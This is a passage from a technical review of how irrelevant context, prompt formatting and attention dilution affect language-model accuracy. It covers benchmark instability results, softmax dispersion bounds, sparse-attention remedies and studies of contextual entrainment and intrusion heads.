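Zhang, Koyejo and Yang therefore gave gpt-5.4 three other kinds of irrelevant context: random tokens from a model's vocabulary, random web pages, and 20 earlier questions from the same benchmark with the model's answers. All three produced Instability and Worst-tail Degradation. The earlier questions and answers produced the most Instability on both benchmarks, which fits the finding that distractors have a larger effect when they resemble the task. Made-up words caused the largest losses on MMLU-Pro but the smallest on SimpleQA, so they aren't always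 the worst case.

The different kinds of context also overlapped somewhat in which questions they affected. The changes they caused had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA, which is low but clearly above the zero correlation found between different models.

Ten tokens of made-up words, perhaps four or five of them, were enough to produce measurable Instability. Longer contexts generally had larger effects, but gpt-5.5's Worst-tail Degradation stopped growing at 100 tokens, while gpt-5.4's was still rising at 10,000. Length also changed which questions were affected. For gpt-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens had a correlation of 0.59 with those caused by 100 tokens, but only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

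In the test with ten tokens, the user's question came straight after the system message in the plain condition, while in the other condition an extra user message came between them. Some of the effect may come from that extra message, whatever it contained. A condition with a harmless filler message, such as a greeting, would help to separate the effect of adding a message from the effect of its content.

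### Reasoning effort and training

The main results show the models where they are most vulnerable. The prompt asked for an answer "along with a brief explanation", and in the examples the answer usually comes first, before the model has worked anything out. Even a low reasoning effort raised gpt-5.4's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 81.2% to 87.9% and sharply reduced both Instability and Worst-tail Degradation, which nearly closed the gap to gpt-5.5. Going from medium to high effort did not further reduce Worst-tail Degradation for either model. At high effort the calculation errors had mostly gone, but gpt-5.4 still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

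Asking for a chain of thought did something similar for gpt-4.1, which has no reasoning mode:

| Benchmark | Instability, without → with chain of thought | Worst-tail Degradation, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 4.3 → 1.3 | 19.7 → 6.4 |
| GPQA | 5.6 → 2.3 | 22.7 → 3.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.0 → 0.8 | 5.4 → 4.8 |
| SimpleQA | 3.1 → 1.7 | 11.8 → 7.6 |

The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, perhaps because thinking step by step does little for a fact the model only half remembers.

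To see where the instability comes from, the researchers tested Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. They used the original MMLU benchmark with 1,000-token contexts. They read the probability of the right option directly from the model instead of sampling answers, so these results need no noise correction.

Instability grew gradually as accuracy improved during pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to continue text. It jumped at the start of the next stage and then settled at a lower level. Fine-tuning on example answers increased it substantially but hardly changed accuracy. Training on pairs of better and worse answers increased it again.

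Worst-tail Degradation also rose after pretraining in two other model families, from 13.7 points in the base version to 21.3 in the finished model for Qwen3.5-9B, and from 24.5 to 40.7 for gemma-4-12B. One possible reason, which the study doesn't test, is that this later training often makes a model's probabilities more extreme. When the model switches away from the right answer, that answer's probability then falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0, whereas in the base model it might have gone from 0.6 to 0.4.

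### Flips from formatting

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) had earlier found a related problem when they changed only the layout of a prompt. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, they varied details such as the punctuation after a label like "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization and the numbering of options. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The gap between the best and worst formats had a median of 7.5 points and reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. A format that worked well for one model often didn't for another, just as nonsense affects different questions in different models.

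Evaluation prompts often include a few solved examples. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character between these examples, trying 30 in all. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 29.4 points for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but the question mark was an extreme case, since the model's average over all 30 characters was 69.3%. A score of 33% is close to guessing on questions with four options, so the model may often have failed to give a gradable answer.

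Grading accounts for a lot of these gaps. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions with 12 prompt templates and graded the results in two ways. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. By that method, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another model read the written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Sclar and colleagues' main results rely on a similar comparison of probabilities, so part of their spread may have the same cause. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), which compares five families of output format in 140,000 answers from four models, also attributes much of the difference in accuracy to whether a program could extract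 the answer.

Hua and colleagues conclude that modern models are more robust to wording than people had believed. That seems right for average accuracy, but their own human grading shows changes underneath. They had people grade 50 questions from each of six benchmarks under all 12 templates, and on only 73% of the questions was the answer right every time or wrong every time. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was 52%. The models used greedy decoding, so ordinary sampling can't explain the other 27%. (Twelve templates do give each question many chances to flip, and the human graders may have made a few mistakes.)

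*A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) also shows that stability can change with little or no change in accuracy. It measures how often answers to MMLU questions flip when the options are reordered. One change to how Claude Haiku 4.5 gave its answers reduced the flip rate by 2.8 points without changing accuracy. Another raised the flip rate by 2.7 points, while accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that the problem will fade as models improve. They gave nine open models 24 versions of each question from six benchmarks, using paraphrases, random strings, different temperatures and so on, and counted how often a model gave the same answer to all 24. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in this measure. On film reviews, where every model was at least 95% accurate, the models were fully consistent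 on 81% to 94% of the examples.

When accuracy is very high, few answers can flip between right and wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, a 2026 study of the American law school admission test, GPT-5 scored 98.8% with one style of prompt and 98.6% with another. The error rates, 1.2% and 1.4%, add up to 2.6%, so at most 2.6% of the answers can have flipped.

Below that level, models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a lot in stability. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b was fully consistent on 78% of a set of yes/no questions and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 56%, though their accuracy differed by one point. On MMLU-Pro without reasoning, gpt-5.4 was one point more accurate than gpt-5.5, but gpt-5.4's losses in the worst tenth were more than twice as large.

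## How attention weight spreads as tokens are added

The 10,000 tokens of made-up words in Zhang, Koyejo and Yang's experiment must have caused some attention dilution, a common explanation for why models do worse on long prompts. The dilution follows from arithmetic, but it is less clear how often a smaller weight on the relevant tokens changes the answer.

### The lead a relevant token needs

Take a head that looks at $n$ tokens, one of which is relevant. The relevant token has an attention score 5 higher than the others, which all score the same. Only differences between scores matter, so the others can count as 0, and the relevant token's weight is

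$$a = \frac{e^5}{e^5 + (n - 1)}$$

Since $e^5$ is about 148, the weight is 0.60 with 100 tokens, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. (Reasoning text that the model writes itself counts towards $n$ too.) Solving for the lead $g$ that keeps the weight at some value $w$ gives

$$g = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + \ln(n-1)$$

To keep an attention weight of 0.60 at 10,000 tokens, the relevant token needs a score lead of about 9.6. Each further tenfold increase in length adds 2.3 to the required lead, so it grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

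A high-scoring distractor reduces the relevant token's weight far more than an ordinary token does. A distractor that scores as high as the relevant token takes as much weight as 148 ordinary tokens. At 100 tokens, one such distractor cuts the relevant token's weight from 0.60 to 0.38, while ten more ordinary tokens cut it only to 0.58. The number of added tokens alone can therefore hardly explain why ten tokens of made-up words changed some of gpt-5.4's answers.

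### The dispersion lemma

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, prove a general version of this result. Their lemma assumes that all scores lie between two fixed numbers, $m$ and $M$, however many tokens there are. If $\delta = M - m$ is the spread and $\theta$ is the temperature inside the softmax (normally 1), the weight $a_k$ of any token $k$ satisfies

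$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta/\theta} \le a_k \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta/\theta}$$

The upper limit holds because the numerator of a weight is at most $e^{M/\theta}$ and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^{m/\theta}$. Swapping $m$ and $M$ gives the lower limit. Both limits shrink in proportion to $1/n$, so the weight of every token, relevant or not, falls towards zero.

The lemma is of little use unless scores stay bounded as the prompt grows, and the paper shows that they do in a standard transformer. The list of possible tokens is finite, so the starting vectors lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map that region to another bounded one. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded at every layer, and so do the scores, which are computed from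 their dot products.

These results do not establish how long a prompt must be before dilution matters. Veličković and colleagues gave about 4,000 tokens of code to two Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, and found average spreads of 5.7 and 5.8. With a spread of 5.7, no token can get more than about 7% of the weight at that length, so the average head was already rather diffuse. But the largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8, and for that head the upper limit stays above 1, and so does not restrict the weight, until the prompt passes about 2.6 million tokens. For the largest spread in Gemma 7B, 32.7, the limit will never matter in practice. A model may well rely on heads with such large spreads when it has to pick out one token.

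The paper shows dispersion in a small model. The researchers trained a single attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items, and it put nearly all its weight on the right one. As they repeatedly doubled the number of items beyond that training limit, the weights became more equal. A model trained on long documents may have learned to score the right item further above the others.

### How trained models divide their attention

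Unlike the heads in the simple example, many real heads put much of their weight on the first few tokens of the prompt. These tokens, known as an attention sink, have no special relevance. *FocuSFT* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method to reduce dilution, reports that a model gave 13.5% of its attention to the content of the context after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after the new method.

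A sink token lowers the relevant token's weight but also makes that weight less sensitive to input length. If the example includes a sink token with a score of 8, the relevant token's weight falls from 0.046 with 100 tokens to 0.011 with 10,000, a factor of 4 compared with 41 without the sink.

Related tokens can also gain attention weight as a group while each one loses some. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) measured attention to a block of repeated text. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the total weight on the block grew from about 0.11 with 3 repetitions to 0.47 with 30. The weight per repetition fell from 0.037 to 0.016, but it would have fallen to 0.004 if the total had stayed at 0.11. Two other models behaved similarly. In the fourth model, ModernBERT-large, which was trained to fill in blanks instead of continuing text, the total levelled off.

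Spread-out attention is sometimes appropriate. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) scored models on their predictions for the last 128 tokens of web documents while varying how much of the earlier text they could see. With more text, the models needed to attend to more tokens to maintain their performance, but their predictions also improved. Ordinary text contains useful tokens as well as clutter, and a head that draws on more of the useful ones will have flatter weights.

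### When a small weight is enough

In the example with 10,000 tokens, the irrelevant ones have a combined weight of 0.985. Their contribution to the residual stream also depends on their value vectors, which could be close to zero. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* about an artificial language with three instructions: write, ignore and read. A 0 or 1 follows each instruction. After "read", the correct bit is the one that followed the latest "write", so the model has to look back past everything in between.

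Suppose the head's value matrix turns every "ignore" token into a vector of zeros, and let $v$ be the value vector of the one "write". The head's output is then $0.60v$ with 100 tokens and $0.015v$ with 10,000. Transformers normally rescale vectors to a standard size, which makes these two outputs identical. Dilution would then do no harm as long as the number of "write" tokens stays limited, since attention weight is still divided among them.

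This may be harder in a large language model because the head's output is only one of many contributions to the stream, and rescaling applies to their sum. A contribution 40 times smaller could be too small to detect in that sum unless the others shrink as well.

The trained flip-flop models give the argument some support. In one case, a model put its largest attention weight on the wrong token but still output the correct bit. When Liu and colleagues accounted for the size of the value vectors, they found that the correct token contributed the most.

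These models also made errors that dilution doesn't explain. The main model, a transformer with six layers and 19 million parameters, was trained on strings in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". It then made occasional errors on strings with 98% or 10% "ignore" instructions. An LSTM, an older type of network without attention, made none in 100 training runs. A training penalty for spread-out attention reduced the transformer's errors by about a factor of ten, but some of the sharpened attention heads then concentrated their weight on the wrong "write". Adding the rare kinds of string to the training data reduced errors the most.

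Language models don't necessarily learn to discard irrelevant content, and some attention heads carry it to the answer. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much of it gets through in BlockSearch, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained the model to read a collection of documents and a query, then return the four-digit code of the document with the answer. Training used 256 documents at a time, while the tests used up to 10,000, or roughly a million tokens.

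The researchers split the attention output of layer 19, where the model settles on the first digit, into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from everything else. This split includes the value vectors, so it shows what the attention heads actually wrote into the stream. The results for MS MARCO, a set of search queries, were as follows:

| Documents | Size of the right document's part | Size of the rest | Right document's part relative to the whole output | Correct answers (%) |
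|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 43.0 | 17.5 | 0.91 | 95.8 |
| 1,000 | 31.0 | 21.1 | 0.74 | 75.2 |
| 2,500 | 7.6 | 33.6 | 0.19 | 43.8 |
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 34.6 | 0.06 | 18.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

Content from the irrelevant documents replaced content from the right document in BlockSearch's output, and the output's overall size shrank by only about a third.

Besides diluting attention, larger collections contained more close competitors, because many of the documents were chosen to resemble the right ones. The right document's own attention scores also fell. BlockSearch processes each document separately, so a document's key vectors can't depend on the rest of the collection. The fall must therefore come from the query vector, presumably because earlier layers had already mixed material from the wrong documents into it.

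The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first among 10,000. The figure is 8% of queries in the text but 100% in a row of the results table. The 8% fits the rest of the discussion better. If it is correct, the heads mostly gave their highest scores to the wrong documents at that size, which is a different problem from ranking the right document first but giving it too little weight.

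### Losses with the filler hidden

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested more directly whether dilution is to blame. They split short problems into the evidence and the question, then put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the two. They first used text from essays as filler, and in later tests used whitespace. They also asked the models, in a separate test, to recite the evidence word for word, to check that they could still find it. With 30,000 tokens of essays, Llama-3.1-8B recited the evidence without error on 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, yet its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%.

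In the strictest condition, they masked the filler, so that no head could give it any weight, but kept the position numbers as if it were there. Accuracy fell even so:

| Task | Llama, no filler → 30,000 masked tokens (%) | Mistral, no filler → 30,000 masked tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed variables | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
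| MMLU (exam questions) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

With the filler masked, the softmax runs over the same tokens as in the short problem, so the filler cannot dilute attention. The losses must have another cause, and only the distance between the evidence and the question has changed. Du and colleagues suspect that models learn a positional bias during training.

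To rule out distance, the researchers also put whitespace before the evidence and kept the question directly after the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of whitespace, accuracy fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. But this time the models could attend to the whitespace, so dilution may have contributed to the drop. No condition removed both dilution and distance. Masking filler placed before both the evidence and the question would do so, but it should change almost nothing, because these two models encode positions as distances between tokens. It's therefore hard to say what effect length alone has.

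Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (not the Liu of the flip-flop paper), argues that masking itself lowers accuracy. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to find a code in a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821." It gave the right code 96% to 99% of the time when it could attend to about 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 48% to 54% of the time when Liu masked the same filler. The likely reason is that models are never trained on text with such gaps.

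Whitespace was also a poor substitute for harmless text. On MMLU, the same model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with 4,096 tokens of neutral filler and 36.0% with whitespace. But Liu tested visible filler on MMLU only up to 4,096 tokens, and nearly all the results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters. Long stretches of neutral text may still lower accuracy on problems that need reasoning.

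Across 126,473 trials with five models, Liu also found that the attention weight on the sentence with the code explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right code lost, while prompt length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the right code lost almost no probability until the weight had fallen to about 0.35, roughly half its value in a short prompt. Below that weight, the loss rose steeply.

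Much of this relation comes from prompts in which another sentence gave the river a different code. That sentence was relevant, and nothing in the prompt showed which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess. In prompts without this conflict, accuracy was 97% to 100%, and attention explained only 2% to 10% of the small variation that remained.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts*, tested whether attention weights cause errors, which correlations like these can't show. They identified heads that control the model's overall attention and found that increasing the attention these heads gave to relevant context reduced distraction. Too little weight on the relevant text therefore seems to cause some errors, though the masking results show that accuracy can also fall without dilution.

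### Sharper attention

Since the required lead grows with the logarithm of $n$, one remedy is to multiply all the scores by $\ln n$. Chiang and Cholak (2022) tried this on translation in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*. The scaling made no significant difference when training and test sentences had similar lengths, but it helped when they trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and tested on longer ones.

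In the running example, suppose the multiplier is set to 1 at 100 tokens. At 10,000 tokens $\ln n$ is twice as large, so the relevant token's lead of 5 becomes 10 and its weight is 0.69 instead of 0.015. But the same multiplication would also increase the lead of a distractor that scores higher than the relevant token. In *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, Nakanishi (2025) builds this scaling into a replacement for softmax and reports faster learning and better retrieval from long prompts. Switching a model to it during or after pretraining gave some of the benefit.

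Entmax, another replacement for softmax, gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. For a token with score $z_i$, the weight is

$$a_i = \big[(\alpha - 1)z_i - \tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

The bracket with the plus sign turns negative numbers into zero, and the threshold $\tau$ is set so that the weights add up to 1. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the formula turns into softmax. With $\alpha = 1.5$, a token that leads all others by at least 2 receives all the weight. The relevant token in the example leads by 5, so it would keep a weight of 1 at any length.

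The drawback is that entmax can cut off useful tokens when the information is spread over many of them. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, therefore developed ASEntmax, which also scales the scores with length in a way that each head learns for itself. They trained models of 420 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens, then had them search for a hidden item in longer ones:

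| Method | 4,000 tokens (%) | 8,000 tokens (%) | 16,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 94.2 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.2 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| Entmax | 89.0 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| ASEntmax | 100.0 | 99.8 | 97.4 |

On a harder version of the search, even ASEntmax found only 25.4% of the items at 8,000 tokens. The ranking of the methods also depends on the task. When small models had to copy sequences 64 times as long as those in training, Scalable-Softmax scored 95.8%, ASEntmax 86.6% and ordinary softmax 85.5%.

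### Leaving out documents and subtracting noise

Gollapudi and colleagues tried several remedies in BlockSearch. One, which they call routing, ranks all the documents by their attention scores at layer 16 and lets only the best 256 through to the later layers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the largest collections, about 10,000 documents for MS MARCO and HotpotQA and 8,600 for Natural Questions (the paper's text has slightly different values for a few of them):

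| Version | MS MARCO | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned constant added to the denominator | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Scores scaled by the log of the number of documents | 16.5 | 56.8 | 30.3 |
| Routing | 18.8 | 78.5 | 34.6 |
| Scaling and routing | 20.5 | 72.5 | 34.3 |
| Conventional search model of the same size | 20.2 | 79.5 | 39.6 |

The learned constant did little because it lowers all of a head's attention weights by the same factor, so the right document's weight doesn't rise relative to the others. Routing removes most of the wrong documents. But it leaves 256, the same number BlockSearch was given at a time in training, so routing may help partly because the later layers then handle as many documents as they were trained on.

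Scaling raised the right document's share of the attention weight at layer 19 from 0.0018 to 0.019. That share was still small, but it was apparently enough to raise accuracy on MS MARCO from almost zero to 16.5%, so a model can sometimes use a document that gets very little weight.

Differential attention tries to cancel the weight on irrelevant tokens by computing two sets of attention weights and subtracting one from the other (Cang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Shared DIFF Transformer*). In the example with 10,000 tokens, suppose the second set gives each token a weight of 0.0001. Full subtraction leaves the relevant token with about 0.0145 and reduces the combined weight of the irrelevant tokens from 0.985 to about −0.0145. This result depends on the second set capturing the noise without the signal. *Shared DIFF Transformer* describes the original design's noise extraction as unstable,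 and *DINT Transformer* (Cang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds that the design is poor at identifying tokens that matter to the text as a whole.

There is little evidence from realistic long prompts. *Integral Transformer* (2025) reports that the developers of differential attention had tested it on long prompts only with artificial tasks that involve finding a hidden item, after extra training on long texts. *Integral Transformer* compares differential attention with standard attention and a new variant on 16 datasets of long documents, but concludes only that removing noise from attention could help.

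## How irrelevant words weaken support for the right answer

Dilution does not explain what the extra words do once some heads attend to them. Kukreja and colleagues studied this in five open models with prompts such as "Computers are useful. The capital of Germany is", where the first sentence mentions neither Germany nor any city.

### Six prefixes for one question

A prefix here is any text placed before the question. The last column shows what each change does to the odds of "Berlin" against a token whose own logit stays the same:

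| Prefix | Kind | Change in the logit of "Berlin" | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | Helpful | +4.8 | about 120 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | Related | +1.8 | 6.0 |
| Calculator. | Random | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| Computers are useful. | Irrelevant | −1.1 | 0.33 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | Irrelevant | −2.3 | 0.10 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | Contradictory | −2.6 | 0.07 |

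The longer sentence about computers did almost as much damage as the false statement about Munich.

The effects are smaller when averaged over many questions. Helpful prefixes raised the right answer's logit by 0.5 to 1.0, depending on the model. Short irrelevant prefixes lowered it by 0.4 to 1.5 in four models and raised it by 0.5 in the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B. Irrelevant paragraphs of about 100 tokens lowered it in all five, by 0.5 to 1.9. For some analyses, the researchers picked the irrelevant sentence that did the most damage on each question, so an ordinary one would usually do less.

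A fall in the right answer's logit doesn't reduce its lead if the competing logits fall by as much. In Llama-3.1-8B, short irrelevant prefixes lowered the right answer's logit by 1.45, but its lead over the strongest competitor shrank by only 0.28, so the competitor's logit evidently fell by nearly as much. The 100-token paragraphs reduced the lead more, by 1.2.

The fall in the logit levelled off at about 50 tokens of irrelevant text, although the researchers tried prefixes of up to 300. If dilution were the only cause, the logit would have kept falling as the text got longer. The fall was about the same when the researchers put the text in the middle of the question or after it.

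### Contextual entrainment

The added sentence also raises the scores of its own words. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that any token already in the prompt becomes more probable, whether or not it is relevant to the question, an effect they call contextual entrainment. For example, putting "Computers are useful." before "The capital of Germany is" makes "useful" a more likely next word, though still a very unlikely one.

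The experiments used LRE, a collection of facts grouped by relation, such as countries and their capitals. Each question was given to five models with and without a prefix, which was either another fact or a single random word, and the logits were compared. The distracting token usually started with a probability between 0.00001 and 0.001, and the prefix could raise that by a factor of 10 to 100. Even a random word became more probable, as "Promotion" did when it was placed before a question about the color of mangoes. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

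The token starts with a probability of 0.1% or less, so a hundredfold increase raises it to 10% at most. In the test on capitals with Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer still had an average rank of 1.00 when the prompt included a distracting capital.

Related text can even help. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football". When a sentence about Russia and the Russian language was added before the prompt, the top continuations changed to "Spanish" and similar words. The added sentence shows what kind of answer is expected, even though it gives no information about Argentina.

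Entrainment resembles a better-known kind of copying called induction. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, an induction head makes the model more likely to output "B" next. Entrainment makes "B" more likely just because it appeared earlier, even if "A" doesn't come up again.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues gave each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 attention heads an on/off switch. They trained the switches to favor the right answer over the distracting one while turning off as few heads as possible. For capitals, the training selected 36 heads. With those heads off, the average rank of the distracting capital among all tokens fell from about 38th to 1,290th, close to the 1,757th place it had with no prefix. The model lost little of its ability to recall other facts or to learn a task from examples in the prompt.

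The search selected a different set for each relation, from 30 heads for countries and languages to 110 for products and companies, so Niu and colleagues concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. Zheng and Shi (2026) revise that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*. They ran similar searches on 19 relations, keeping the top 80 heads each time, and one more search on a mixture of relations. The mixed set shared an average of 33 heads with each single-relation set, compared with about 6 expected by chance, and 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one single-relation set. Heads selected on one relation still worked best on that relation. A shared core of heads seems to do most of the copying, while the rest vary with the relation.

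### Larger models copy more and still get further ahead

Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured entrainment in seven Cerebras-GPT models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. They fitted a power law to the results,

$$E(N) = a \cdot N^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $E$ is how much the prefix raises the logit of its own distracting word. A negative exponent $b$ means that larger models copy less.

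| Prefix | Rise in the smallest model | Rise in the largest model | Exponent $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.14 |
| Irrelevant | 3.02 | 4.61 | +0.09 |
| Random | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

By these exponents, a model ten times as large copies a random word 1.6 times as strongly and a false answer less than half as strongly. All four trends had the same direction in six models from another family, Pythia. The paper suggests that larger models are better both at copying patterns and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they have learned, and that the filtering doesn't stop an irrelevant word because the word doesn't conflict with anything they have learned.

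As models get larger, the copied word's logit rises, but the right answer's logit rises faster. After an irrelevant prefix, the right answer's logit led the copied word's by 3.3 in the smallest Cerebras model and by 6.0 in the largest, so the largest model is less likely to answer with the copied word. The paper's conclusion that larger models are worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens is true of the copied word's logit, but not of its logit relative to the right answer's.

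The effect of model size also depends on what is measured. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured how much more likely a model becomes to repeat a whole sentence placed before the question. They used four newer model families with up to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, the effect shrank for true facts and survey opinions but grew slightly for false statements, which is the opposite of the result for single words. The added sentence also had more influence in larger models on sentences that did not appear in the prompt. Liu and Chu think that larger models respond more to the topic and style of the context and less to its exact words.

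### Why copying is not enough

Suppose "Berlin" has a logit of 5, "useful" has a logit of 0 and nothing else matters. "Berlin" then has a probability of 99.3%. If copying raises the logit of "useful" to 3, the probability of "Berlin" drops to 88.1%, but its logit is still 5. Competition from another word can make the right answer less probable without changing its logit, so it doesn't explain a fall of 1.1 in the logit of "Berlin".

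Accuracy doesn't follow entrainment closely either. Liu and Chu put a true fact about something else in front of each question, such as "Paris is part of France." before a question about Tokyo. This lowered the average accuracy of six models from 77.5% to 60.7%. Turning off the entrainment heads for each relation removed nearly all of the entrainment, but accuracy with the prefix rose only to 62.1%. This is partly because turning off these heads also lowered accuracy without any prefix, from 77.5% to 70.7%. The gap between accuracy with and without the prefix therefore shrank from about 17 points to 9. Copying seems to cause a good part of the loss in this test, but not all of it.

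It is less certain how reliably irrelevant text lowers the right answer's own logit. Niu and colleagues found a small drop with irrelevant or random text in four of their five models, all but the instruction-tuned one. In the study of model size, irrelevant text hardly changed the logit, with average shifts between −0.06 and +0.40. The two papers by Kukreja's group give opposite results for Pythia-6.9B. *Better and Worse with Scale* reports a rise of 0.38 after irrelevant text, while *The Intrusion Pathway* reports a fall of 0.53 after short irrelevant prefixes. This may be because they used different selections of facts and sentences. Irrelevant text evidently does not always cause the fall that the Intrusion Pathway is meant to explain.

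### The Intrusion Pathway

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues followed the prefix through the network in search of the point where "Berlin" loses support.

Feed-forward networks add information associated with a word to the stream at that word's position, a process known as enrichment. The researchers first measured enrichment for the word "Germany" by comparing how strongly these updates supported words associated with Germany and words associated with another subject. The difference was practically the same with and without an irrelevant prefix, so the information about Germany doesn't disappear. The feed-forward networks also enrich "Computers" with related words, even though the question isn't about computers.

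Some attention heads then copy words from the prefix to the last position, where the model produces its answer. Kukreja and colleagues call them parroting heads. To confirm that these heads copy the word itself, the researchers replaced the value vector at one position with that of another word and kept all the attention weights fixed. The heads' output shifted towards the replacement word. In a second test, they removed the repeated word that induction relies on, and 7% to 26% of the copying remained. Much of the copying is therefore ordinary induction, and entrainment by a stray word relies on the copying that remains without it. Some heads copy a mixture of several words at once, such as "Computers", "mathematical" and "simulations".

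The parroting heads don't seem to cause the drop in the score of "Berlin". When the researchers blocked eight of them in each model from attending to an irrelevant prefix, the right answer's logit changed by about 0.01 or less in four models and rose by 0.1 in Pythia.

The next possible cause was a group of attention heads in the middle layers, called relational readers, that pick up the answer when the prefix contains it. They put 19% to 27% of their attention on the right answer in a helpful sentence, but only about 1% on unrelated filler. They respond to the type of word as well as the sentence around it, so a city such as "Madrid" attracts a lot of attention even outside a statement about capitals, while "computers" attracts very little.

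The information about Germany survives, and the heads that locate an answer attend little to the irrelevant words, but something in the middle layers still changes. Kukreja and colleagues kept the irrelevant prefix in the prompt but replaced the output of every attention head in the middle third of the network, at the last position, with its output from a run on the question alone. This restored 41% to 90% of the lost logit in four of the models, but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Blocking the same heads from attending to the prefix raised the logit by at most 0.17. The prefix has presumably already changed the question's vectors by the time the middle layers run, and blocking direct attention to the prefix can't undo that.

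Replacing the whole middle block also discards helpful information, so it isn't a usable defense. For example, if the prefix is "Germany's capital city is Berlin.", the replacement outputs come from a run without that sentence, so they lack any information the heads had gained from it. In the experiments, the replacement removed 33% to 87% of the benefit of helpful context.

### Heads whose support for the answer weakens

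Kukreja and colleagues then looked for individual heads that attend to the irrelevant prefix and at the same time contribute less to the right answer. They rated each head $h$ by what they call its intrusion score, written here as $S_h$:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} A_{hi}\,\max(0,\; g_{hi} - g'_{hi})$$

For question $i$, $A_{hi}$ is the total attention weight that head $h$ gives to the irrelevant prefix from the last position. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit is $g_{hi}$ for the question alone and $g'_{hi}$ with the prefix. If a head puts 0.3 of its attention on "Computers are useful." and its contribution to the logit for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.3, this question adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the sum. If its contribution rises, the question adds nothing. The head's score is this sum divided by the number of questions, $N$, and the heads with the highest scores are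 the intrusion heads. Most of them are in the last third of the network.

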